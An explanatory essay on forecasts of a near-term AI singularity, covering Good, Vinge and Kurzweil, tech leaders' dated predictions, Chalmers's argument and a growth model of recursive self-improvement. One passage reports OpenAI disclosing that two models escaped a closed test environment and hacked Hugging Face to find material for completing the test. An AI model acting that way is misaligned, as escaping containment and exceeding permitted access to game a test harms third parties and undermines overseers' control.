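# Forecasts of a near-term AI singularity and the arguments for and against them

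## What is a singularitarian forecast?

A singularitarian forecast predicts when the technological singularity, or one of the changes expected to come with it, will happen. The singularity is a supposed future point at which machines improve themselves so fast, or so far beyond human ability, that people can no longer foresee what comes next. A singularitarian expects such a point, usually within decades, and thinks people can make it turn out well. For most of the idea's history, it was discussed mainly by a small circle of mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers. People who run large AI companies now discuss it publicly, and several of them expect AI to end cancer, greatly lengthen life and take over most office work within a few years.

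### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" seems to go back to the mathematician John von Neumann. After he died in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technological progress, which gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann apparently had technology in general in mind. In 1951, Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control, according to a timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012).

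Most later forecasts rely on a mechanism described by the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He expected it to be a very large artificial neural network, taught partly by positive and negative reinforcement, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build it before the end of the twentieth century. According to *Machines of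 Loving Grace*, a book chapter critical of Kurzweil's version of the idea, Good had written in 1962 that the machine would probably arrive by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, says in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* that his first printed piece on the singularity was a magazine column in January 1983. The text that people still cite is his later paper for a NASA symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably an easier route than pure AI.

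Vinge was also unusually careful about dates. A friend had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within thirty years for the last thirty years, so Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. If he was wrong, he wrote, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. His estimate was very uncertain. At a workshop in 1992, some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's computing power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which might make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion.

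The word "singularitarian" originally covered anyone who advocated the idea that technology would cause a singularity. Around 2000, as believers became a movement, *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) narrowed it to people who think the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who work to bring it about. This excluded anyone who wanted a private singularity and was content to leave everyone else behind. Usage has since loosened again. The futurist David Wood, who has the word on his business card, explains it in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* as a set of views about how human-level AI might emerge. The activist sense still matters when judging forecasts, because predicting a near date helps a cause attract people and money. But people who work towards an event also often know more about it than bystanders do.

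### Kurzweil's law and his dates

The most popular version of the idea comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that technological progress speeds itself up, because people use the best tools of one period to make the tools of the next, and because a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more resources. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, but he claims that another method then takes over and the overall trend continues. His main evidence was data on 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, spanning five successive kinds of hardware. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

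Kurzweil went on to claim that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. Assuming that the rate doubles every decade gives roughly this figure. The first ten years, at twice the starting rate, count for 20 years, the next ten count for 40, and so on up to a tenth decade at 1,024 times the starting rate, for a total of 20,460. This is an overestimate, because it applies to each whole decade a rate reached only at the end. Smooth growth would give about 14,800. A larger problem is that there is no agreed measure of a "year of progress", as there is for computing speed per dollar, and the doubling every decade is Kurzweil's own reading of history.

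To support that reading, he drew up a list of milestones, from the first cells to the internet, that get closer together towards the present. *Machines of Loving Grace* includes his graph with the objection that it shows a linear countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale rather than an exponential trend. The objection seems right, because people remember more of the recent past than of the distant past. A list drawn up in 1900 would probably have shown milestones getting closer together towards 1900.

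Other critics doubt that the curve can continue. The historian Michael Bess (Bess, in *Appendix L*) considers exponential growth unsustainable in practice. The economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005 and reprinted the review two decades later. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, identifies Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the key to the forecast of superhuman computers. Kurzweil, however, expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and something else to replace it. The disagreement is therefore about whether a replacement will always turn up. Five kinds of hardware in one industry are some evidence that it might, but they are weak evidence for a law that is supposed to cover all technology and biological evolution.

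Kurzweil forecasts human-level AI for 2029 and the singularity for 2045. He gave the 2045 date in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and Mediafax reports in *„Profetul” singularității* that the 2024 sequel keeps both dates. In an interview on Science Friday, he again stood by 2045 and said that AI would probably pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be mistaken for a person in conversation, somewhat before 2029.

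Kurzweil's dates, 2029 and 2045, have stayed the same, but the events attached to them have changed. In *The Singularity Countdown*, a podcast summary posted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he drops the Turing test as the milestone for 2029 because passing it only requires matching an ordinary person, and asks for expertise in thousands of fields instead. The gain in intelligence that he expects by 2045 is a billionfold in one quotation, a millionfold in another and a thousandfold in the podcast summary. Fortune describes the event he predicts for 2045 as the moment when "strictly biological" humans can no longer comprehend technological progress. His admirer Peter Diamandis, in Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)* (2026), describes it as the point where AI surpasses all human intelligence combined and begins to improve itself.

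### Four senses of "singularity"

These are different events, and one could happen without the others.

Good and Vinge's forecasts center on a runaway process in which machines design better machines at a rising rate. Suppose, for illustration, that the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would then fit into four years, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4. The number of generations would go to infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Physical limits would prevent this well before that date. The argument for an intelligence explosion has to establish that generations of AI really would shorten in this way.

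An exponential curve multiplies by the same factor in each unit of time, so its value is finite on every date and no year stands out as a break. Kurzweil accepts this, and he allows the growth rate itself to rise as long as it stays finite. In his account, the change looks like a rupture only to people with unenhanced brains. Getting 2045 from the curve therefore requires choosing a threshold, such as a billionfold gain, and a different threshold gives a different year.

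Calling the singularity a limit to prediction makes a claim about forecasters more than about machines. Vinge called it a point where "our models must be discarded", and wrote that science-fiction authors had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Kurzweil disagrees, and thinks that people can already make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. If nobody can foresee what comes after it, nobody can promise that it will lead to long life and the end of disease.

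Kurzweil envisions that after the singularity, people will merge with machines by connecting their brains to them, and become vastly smarter. This merger doesn't require runaway AI progress, because brain implants could improve slowly over a century. Runaway AI progress could also happen without changing human brains.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has recently asserted a version of the claim that "the singularity has begun". On Kurzweil's smooth curve, the claim is true but nearly empty, since he holds that progress has been accelerating since life began. In the merger sense it is false, because nobody has multiplied their intelligence by joining their brain to a computer. The claim depends on evidence about AI research only in the runaway sense. Opinions in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* range from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sees the "first stirrings" of self-improvement,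 to the technology executive Robert Szczerba, who grants that a gentler change may be under way but finds no evidence of a runaway cycle. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the AI critic Gary Marcus rejects the claim under each of several meanings and complains that the executives who make it never define "singularity".

### Names for levels of AI

Many forecasters now avoid the word "singularity" and name a level of AI instead. The most common is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition doesn't specify whether AI must match an ordinary adult or the best specialist in each field. These are very different standards, and forecast dates depend on which one is used. Writers also disagree on how AGI relates to the singularity. Marcus places the singularity a step beyond AGI, whereas Transpolitica's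 *The Singularity Principles* treats it as the arrival of AGI together with the accompanying change in the human condition.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, which is roughly what Good called an ultraintelligent machine. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did, however it works.

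Of these terms, superintelligence requires the most ability and transformative AI the least, since a system with large gaps in its abilities could still transform the economy if it did enough valuable work. AGI and powerful AI lie in between, with powerful AI usually the higher bar because it requires exceptional skill. But transformative AI also requires that the world actually change, which depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. Powerful AI could therefore exist for years before anyone could fairly call it transformative.

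### What a testable forecast needs

Checking a forecast requires a recognisable event, a date by which it should happen, a probability, and the conditions under which the forecast applies. The classic forecasts vary in how well they specify these.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine | By the end of the twentieth century | "More probable than not" | None attached to the date, though he doubted that enough money would be forthcoming |
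| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any of four routes | 2005 to 2030 | No figure; he would "be surprised" by a date outside the range | Hardware keeps improving, and the brain is not vastly more powerful than the usual estimates |
| Kurzweil, first date | Human-level AI, on a test that has changed | 2029 | None | New methods keep replacing exhausted ones |
| Kurzweil, second date | A merger that multiplies human intelligence | 2045 | None | The same |

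The predicted event is usually the weakest part of a singularitarian forecast. According to The Week, Bostrom compares the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a person crossing the horizon notices nothing special at the time. If he is right, people couldn't use the singularity to check a forecast because they wouldn't notice it happening.

Consider a typical vague claim: "AI will soon improve itself faster than people can follow." A testable version might run as follows.

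> There is a 30 per cent chance that, by 31 December 2030, AI systems at some company will have designed and trained three successive models without direction from human researchers. To count, each model must take less time than the one before and bring at least as large a gain on a test that outsiders fixed in advance. The forecast lapses if governments or companies halt the training of leading models for more than six months, or if outsiders cannot inspect the records.

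The 30 per cent is only an illustration. The forecast now gives a date instead of "soon", and a series of shrinking intervals instead of "faster than people can follow", which nobody can observe. It includes conditions because a halt in training would be no evidence about whether the process works. If training halts, the forecast is void and should not be counted as a failure.

Probabilities are judged over many forecasts. Someone who gives an event a 30 per cent chance has not made a mistake if it doesn't happen. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.49 if it does, while a forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.81 if it doesn't and 0.01 if it does. Researchers call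 a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive a "timeline". More careful forecasters spread their probability over many years, which lets others score their timelines before the last date has passed.

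## What have technology leaders predicted, and by when?

Dario Amodei became interested in AI around 2005, after reading Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. In Búsqueda's *Dario Amodei, líder de Anthropic*, he says he wouldn't endorse the whole book because some of its ideas seem like science fiction to him. But he credits Kurzweil with seeing that exponential growth in computing power would eventually lead to human-level AI. Amodei now runs Anthropic, and he and his rivals have given their own dates, all earlier than Kurzweil's 2045 and several earlier than his 2029.

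These forecasts are easy to misquote. A leader may state a condition on one occasion and omit it on another, and reporters often leave out the qualifications that leaders do state.

### The end of disease

Amodei's best-known forecast comes from his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that once powerful AI exists, it will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. By his definition, such a system must outdo Nobel laureates and be able to direct laboratory experiments through a computer, and its owners must be able to run millions of copies of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer.

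He guesses that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, come about once a year and drive more than half of progress in biology, and that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often. At ten times the usual rate, 5 to 10 years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress. He is very skeptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. For similar reasons, he rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days, which is what he takes "the Singularity" to mean.

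The essay also lists what this progress might achieve. Amodei thought that cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95 per cent or more, although some rare cancers might persist. He expected AI to prevent Alzheimer's disease but doubted that anyone could easily reverse the damage in people who already have it. He predicted only better treatment for heart disease. He guessed that medicine could cure most mental illness and that the human lifespan would double to about 150 years. All of this might happen "7-12 years from now" on what he called an aggressive timeline. That allows two years for powerful AI to arrive, in 2026, and another 5 to 10 years for the results, which would therefore come between 2031 and 2036 at the earliest.

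Amodei has since made shorter and bolder statements. In August 2026 he wrote on X that "it will actually be possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years", according to CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*. The quote doesn't mention powerful AI, so a reader would naturally count the years from the date of the post. *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 10 November, Anthropic began marketing its shares with a video for investors, in which Amodei said he thought cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in under ten years. He went on to say "if we do this right", but he was referring to an "age of miracles" in general, and this condition is different from powerful AI existing.

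Amodei also predicted more in the video than in the essay. It can be "possible to cure" a disease as soon as a treatment exists, but the disease becomes a relic only after nearly everyone who needs the treatment has received it. He went from predicting improved treatment for heart disease to predicting its disappearance, and he no longer made an exception for people who already have Alzheimer's.

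Perhaps he stopped stating the condition because he thinks powerful AI is almost here. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it could be as little as one to two years away, though it could also be considerably further out. Adding 5 to 10 years to 2027 or 2028 gives 2032 to 2038, and most of that range falls before the video's deadline of November 2036. The two forecasts would differ more if powerful AI came later. If it arrived in 2035, the 5-to-10-year forecast would run until 2040 or 2045, but the video's deadline would still be November 2036.

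He still sometimes includes the condition. In an essay on AI policy, which Transformer quotes, he asked regulators to prepare for a wave of excellent drugs "if my predictions about AI are correct". In their letter to investors, Anthropic's founders wrote only of "potentially curing" the major diseases. When the shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei said that "sufficiently powerful AI, working in concert with humans, could compress" a century of medical progress into a decade, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*. That wording suggests he thinks the 5 to 10 years have not yet begun. The unconditional versions come from a social-media post and a video for investors, while the careful ones come mostly from written documents.

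The video is also hard to reconcile with what Amodei wrote on X in August. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, he called the claim that AI will cure cancer "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and added that most people find it deceptive. According to Ma (2026), he vowed to avoid empty promises until there were real accomplishments. Three months later he predicted the end of four diseases in less than ten years. Doctors and drug-company executives quickly disputed that timeline.

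Other leaders have been vaguer about disease. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI company DeepMind, said in 2025 that curing all disease was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so", which would mean by about 2035 (quoted in Dattani and Trefethen, *Will AI solve medicine?*). At a Google conference in May 2026, he spoke only of "one day solving all disease". Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that "maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer", provided that AI stayed on its expected trajectory. Ten gigawatts is an amount of electrical power for running computers, and Altman gave no date. Transformer estimates that AI data centers worldwide had reached about 30 gigawatts by August 2026. Altman presumably meant 10 gigawatts controlled by one company, but he didn't specify this.

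### Office work

In May 2025, Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years and raise US unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent, according to HotNews' *Șeful unei companii de top din Silicon Valley*. In a television interview with Anderson Cooper that November, he confirmed a timeframe of "one to five years" but described this as the future "we could see, if we don't become aware of this problem now", according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*. The forecast therefore applies only if nobody intervenes, so if governments acted and the jobs survived, that wouldn't show Amodei had been wrong about AI.

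Amodei's range of one to five years runs from May 2026 to May 2030. By August 2026, Ma was writing in Fortune that Amodei had predicted AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs. Omitting "entry-level" makes the claim much larger, since most office workers are past that stage. Ma also reports that by then Amodei had softened his warning and was calling AI a multiplier of output, and that Altman had changed his message in a similar way, as both companies prepared to go public.

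Amodei made a shorter-term forecast about software engineers at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do* (Rahul M, 2026) quotes him as saying "I think… I don't know… we might be six to twelve months away" from a model that does most, "maybe all", of their work from start to finish. *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year* (IBTimes UK, 2026) dates his remarks to 20 January 2026, so his forecast points to a date between July 2026 and January 2027.

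That headline overstates Amodei's claim. He said some of Anthropic's engineers no longer write code and instead edit what the model writes, but those engineers still have jobs. The forecast could come true without ending the profession, because a model could take over most of what engineers did in 2025 while the engineers moved on to checking its work or deciding what to build.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made the broadest of these claims. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that most tasks done at a computer, including those of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", or between February and August 2027, as The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* reports. He attached no condition to the forecast. According to Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, he argued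 that computing power is growing exponentially. The headline on Angelo's article broadened the claim from most of those tasks to "all white-collar work".

In that interview, Suleyman said he expected AI to reach human-level performance on most or all professional tasks, and to have automated most of those tasks within 18 months. Companies can test the performance claim by trying out a model. Automation also requires them to buy the model, trust it and reorganize their work around it, which can take years after the model is good enough. Growth in computing power is some evidence for the performance claim but very little for the automation claim.

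His boss, Microsoft head Satya Nadella, sees the future of office work differently. He expects AI to automate existing mental tasks while new and more demanding ones appear. Both could be right about tasks, since AI might automate most of today's tasks while people keep their jobs by doing new ones. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman similarly expected "whole classes of jobs going away" but thought that people would find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. He also thought that experts would probably still be much better than novices if they adopted the new tools.

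### Human-level AI

The nearest-term forecasts in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) are about steps toward superintelligence. Altman wrote that systems that can figure out novel insights would "likely" arrive in 2026 and that robots that can do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027. A year later, The Indian Express reported that he had predicted such robots would be commonplace by 2027, but he had written only about their arrival, which could mean a single working robot. Both original forecasts are hard to check because he didn't say how novel the insights must be or which tasks the robots should do.

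At a summit in India in February 2026, Altman said that AI could reach superintelligence within two years. NDTV reports this as a forecast of AGI for 2028, although superintelligence normally means something well beyond AGI. Hassabis told an Axios journalist in May 2026 that he expected AGI in 2029 or 2030.

Amodei avoids the term AGI, but his dates are earlier. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), he calls himself "one of the most bullish about AI capabilities improving very fast". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote in January 2026 that if exponential progress continued, "which is not certain", AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He thought the trend had held for a decade.

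Elon Musk's dates are earlier still, and they have moved. In 2024 he defined AGI as AI "smarter than the smartest human" and said it would come "probably next year, within two years", NDTV reports. At Davos in January 2026, he thought it could arrive as early as that year. Marcus counts AGI by 2025 among Musk's failed predictions. That is fair for "probably next year", but "within two years" gave Musk until some time in 2026, so his newer date falls at the end of his original period. The newer forecast is weaker because it sets no latest date, so it would not be proved wrong if 2026 ended without AGI.

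The leaders disagree by more than the difference between their dates. Musk's definition of AGI is stricter than the usual one, yet he gives the earliest date. If Hassabis used Musk's definition, his date would presumably be even later.

The table lists the main forecasts. Due dates run from the day of each statement, except for Amodei's 2024 essay, where he gave a different starting point.

| Speaker and occasion | Predicted event | Condition or hedge | Due |
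|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, essay, October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine | Powerful AI must exist first | 5 to 10 years after it arrives; 2031 to 2036 if it arrives in 2026 |
| Amodei, Axios, May 2025 | Loss of up to half of entry-level office jobs | "Could"; assumes no intervention | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| Amodei, Davos, January 2026 | AI does most or all of software engineers' work | "I don't know… we might be" | July 2026 to January 2027 |
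| Amodei, X, August 2026 | It is possible to cure most human disease | None in the quoted sentence | August 2031 to August 2036 |
| Amodei, investor video, November 2026 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness are "relics of the past" | "I think" | Before November 2036 |
| Altman, essay, June 2025 | AI figures out novel insights | "Likely" | End of 2026 |
| Altman, essay, June 2025 | Robots do tasks in the real world | "May" | End of 2027 |
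| Altman, India, February 2026 | Superintelligence | "Could" | February 2028 |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AI helps to cure all disease | "Maybe" | About 2035 |
| Hassabis, Axios, May 2026 | AGI | An estimate | 2029 or 2030 |
| Suleyman, Financial Times, February 2026 | AI fully automates most office tasks done at a computer | None | February to August 2027 |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | "Probably" 2025 | 2026 at the latest |
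| Musk, Davos, January 2026 | AGI | "Could" | 2026 at the earliest; no latest date |

None of these forecasts includes a numerical probability. The speakers used the words "likely", "may" and "might", so nobody could calculate a Brier score for any of them without first guessing what probabilities they meant.

### Has the singularity begun?

Some leaders now say the singularity has already arrived. Musk posted this on X in mid-2026, and Altman made the same claim a few weeks later on a podcast released on 25 July. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), and he expected it to be "hugely positive" for the world.

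Neither man defined the word, and journalists defined it differently. ABC News explained the singularity as a threshold at which AI can improve itself, leading to rapid progress that people may struggle to control. NDTV had defined it in May as the point when AI surpasses human intelligence. Readers of the two reports would come away with quite different ideas of what Altman had claimed.

In his own writing, he seems to make a milder claim than either. In the 2025 essay, he wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that progress follows "one smooth curve", which is close to Kurzweil's view. He argued that AI tools were already helping researchers build better AI, but called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from AI that updates its own code entirely by itself. According to The Indian Express, he said again on the podcast that no single moment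 marked the tipping point. If that is what he means, he is claiming little more than that progress continues to accelerate. Yet he begins the essay by declaring that "we are past the event horizon", and an event horizon is a definite boundary, which a smooth curve doesn't have. Marcus calls the essay self-contradictory, and he seems right on this point.

Marcus also tests the claim against other people's definitions, including technological growth beyond human control. He replies that people can still switch AI off, and that greed is the main reason they don't. A few days before the podcast came out, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to look for material that would help them complete the test. Marcus dismisses this as a drill because a person at OpenAI started the test and the company's ordinary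 safeguards were off. That doesn't fully answer the worry, since OpenAI says the models carried out the attack on their own. But even a serious loss of control over two models isn't evidence that AI is designing better AI at a rising rate.

Marcus tests AI against Good's definition, a machine far beyond any human mind, using ten tasks from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. AI that matched the best human experts should be able to do all ten, but Marcus counts at most two that current systems can do. He has a stake in the bet and does the counting himself, so an independent judge's count would be better evidence. Even a much higher count wouldn't prove that AI meets Good's definition, because Good's machine would have to exceed the best experts at everything.

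Marcus also cites companies that boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again. This is evidence against the idea that AI can already do most jobs. It is weaker evidence against a runaway process, which could begin inside a few AI laboratories while employers elsewhere still needed people.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, think that comparing AI with human intelligence is confused. They argue in an article quoted by The Week that there is "no single ladder" that people and machines are climbing. AI is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others that any child can do, but because it talks like us, we imagine its mind is catching up with ours. If they are right, there may never be a date on which AI surpasses human intelligence in general, and NDTV's definition fails. Their objection applies less to Good's mechanism,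 because machines could become better than people at designing AI while remaining worse at many other tasks.

Bostrom thinks current AI lacks the important ability to keep learning from experience. He compares working with it to having a brilliant and well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He also compares the singularity to a black hole. If a person who crosses the event horizon notices nothing unusual, Altman's impression that we have crossed it is not much evidence that we have.

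Jensen Huang, the head of AI chipmaker Nvidia, dismisses talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up". Hassabis takes a position between Huang's and Altman's. In May 2026 he said that people would come to realize they had been "standing at the foothills of singularity", a phrase that even Marcus considers safer. It is safer partly because it puts the singularity in the future, and partly because Hassabis didn't say how far away it is.

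Altman and Amodei also disagree about what a good outcome depends on. On the podcast, Altman called some other companies' visions "quite terrifying" and said the choice ahead is between "AI authoritarianism or liberty". He wants to put AI in the hands of the public, and thinks people have always lost in the long run by trading liberty for safety. Amodei wants governments to be able to block the release of unsafe AI. In August he argued that suitable rules could limit the power of the leading AI companies while still allowing models that anyone can download. The two were closer in June 2025. In his essay that month, Altman put solving the alignment problem, which he described as getting AI to do what people really want over the long term, ahead of making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

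## Why might AI that designs better AI lead to an intelligence explosion?

AI that designs better AI would lead to an intelligence explosion only if the ability to do AI research grew faster than the difficulty of the research that remained. Each generation of AI could be smarter than the one before and still bring a smaller gain, because earlier generations had already made the easy improvements. Progress would then slow down, so Good was too quick to write that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine.

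### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's idea into a series of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
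3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each step assumes that nothing prevents it. Chalmers uses the term "defeater" for something that keeps people or machines from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a general reluctance to build such machines. If a lack of ability also counted, the argument would say only that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it, which is true of anything. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, since people might decide against building smarter AI, or the AI systems might decide against building their successors.

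His timescale is much longer than the company leaders'. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still reject every date that Amodei, Altman and Musk have given.

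Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain seems to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people working deliberately should be able to produce it much faster. A critic can reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. Chalmers admits that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, but he still thinks that, on balance, the reasons support the premise.

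Whether human-level AI leads to something smarter depends on how people build it. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, because a more accurate simulation only gets closer to the original brain. Machine learning looks much more promising, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading AI comes from machine learning, so the premise that human-level AI would lead to smarter AI is probably the easiest to grant.

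The last step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI could build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, AI would be more than a hundred times as intelligent after 49 generations as at the start. If the gain instead halved each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above where it began, even though every generation would still be smarter than its maker.

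Chalmers defends proportionality by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that Turing is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries had not yet been made. The example is therefore weak evidence about whether returns would hold up over many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also points out that many people more intelligent than Turing presumably couldn't have designed a computer, so the example concerns design ability, not intelligence.

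Chalmers's argument works for any ability that amplifies itself, so he can answer the point about design ability by replacing "intelligence" with "programming ability" throughout. But that version shows only that programming ability would explode. Whether the ability to do biology or run a company would explode too depends on how closely those abilities correlate with programming ability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimizing AI systems against research benchmarks, from the broad ones that matter to the economy. An explosion in the narrow abilities could leave cancer research largely unchanged.

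I don't think Chalmers has an answer to the complaint that Turing is one early data point. Settling the question requires measurements of how research gets harder over time, and a model that uses them.

### A growth model

Chalmers's percentages apply to generations of AI, and they leave open how long a generation takes. Forty-nine generations could pass in four years or in four centuries. Most recent work on the question uses an equation adapted from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, apply it to AI software. In its simplest form it reads:

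A′/A = c · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of AI software, and A′/A is its proportional growth rate. S is the amount of research effort, and c is a constant that sets the initial pace. The exponent λ measures the returns to effort, and is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, the growth rate halves each time the level of software doubles, if effort stays the same.

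As long as people do all the research, better software doesn't add to S. Growth slows down unless companies keep hiring. Once AI does the research, S grows with A: if better software lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, its research effort doubles. Putting S in proportion to A turns the equation into:

A′/A = k · A^(λ−β)

where k is another constant. Progress now speeds up if λ is greater than β, stays at a steady exponential rate if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. The condition that λ exceeds β does the same job here as proportionality does in Chalmers's argument, with the advantage that economists can try to measure it.

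Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which gives the following results.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.07 | 13.9 years | Never completed |
| 0 | 1 | 10 years | Never completed |
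| 0.1 | 0.93 | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | Just under 2 years | 2 years |

At λ − β = 1, the doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the tenth takes about 17 hours. Nobody could train a new model that often unless training had become vastly faster. At λ − β = 0.1, the equation also goes to infinity at a definite date, so it describes an intelligence explosion in the mathematical sense. But the doublings shorten slowly. The second takes 11.2 months, and it takes until the eleventh for the doubling time to fall to half that of the first. In the case where progress is slowing, the second doubling takes 12.9 months, so people living through it would need very good data to tell the two cases apart.

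Growth can accelerate and still be slow. If λ exceeds β, each doubling takes less time than the last, but a forecast of dramatic change within a few years also requires either that λ be much larger than β or that the first doubling be very short.

### Bottlenecks

The model assumes that AI can take over research as a whole. If some of the work can't be sped up, that part soon takes up most of the time. Let s be the share of the original time that goes to such work, and suppose that AI makes everything else k times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

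1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

which can never exceed 1/s. Take a project of ten weeks, with nine weeks of thinking and coding and one week of waiting for computers. If AI does the nine weeks' work a hundred times faster, the project takes 1.09 weeks and the speed-up is about 9.2. Infinitely fast AI would only raise it to 10. Thorstad uses the same proportions, following the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, to show how a single slow component limits an algorithm.

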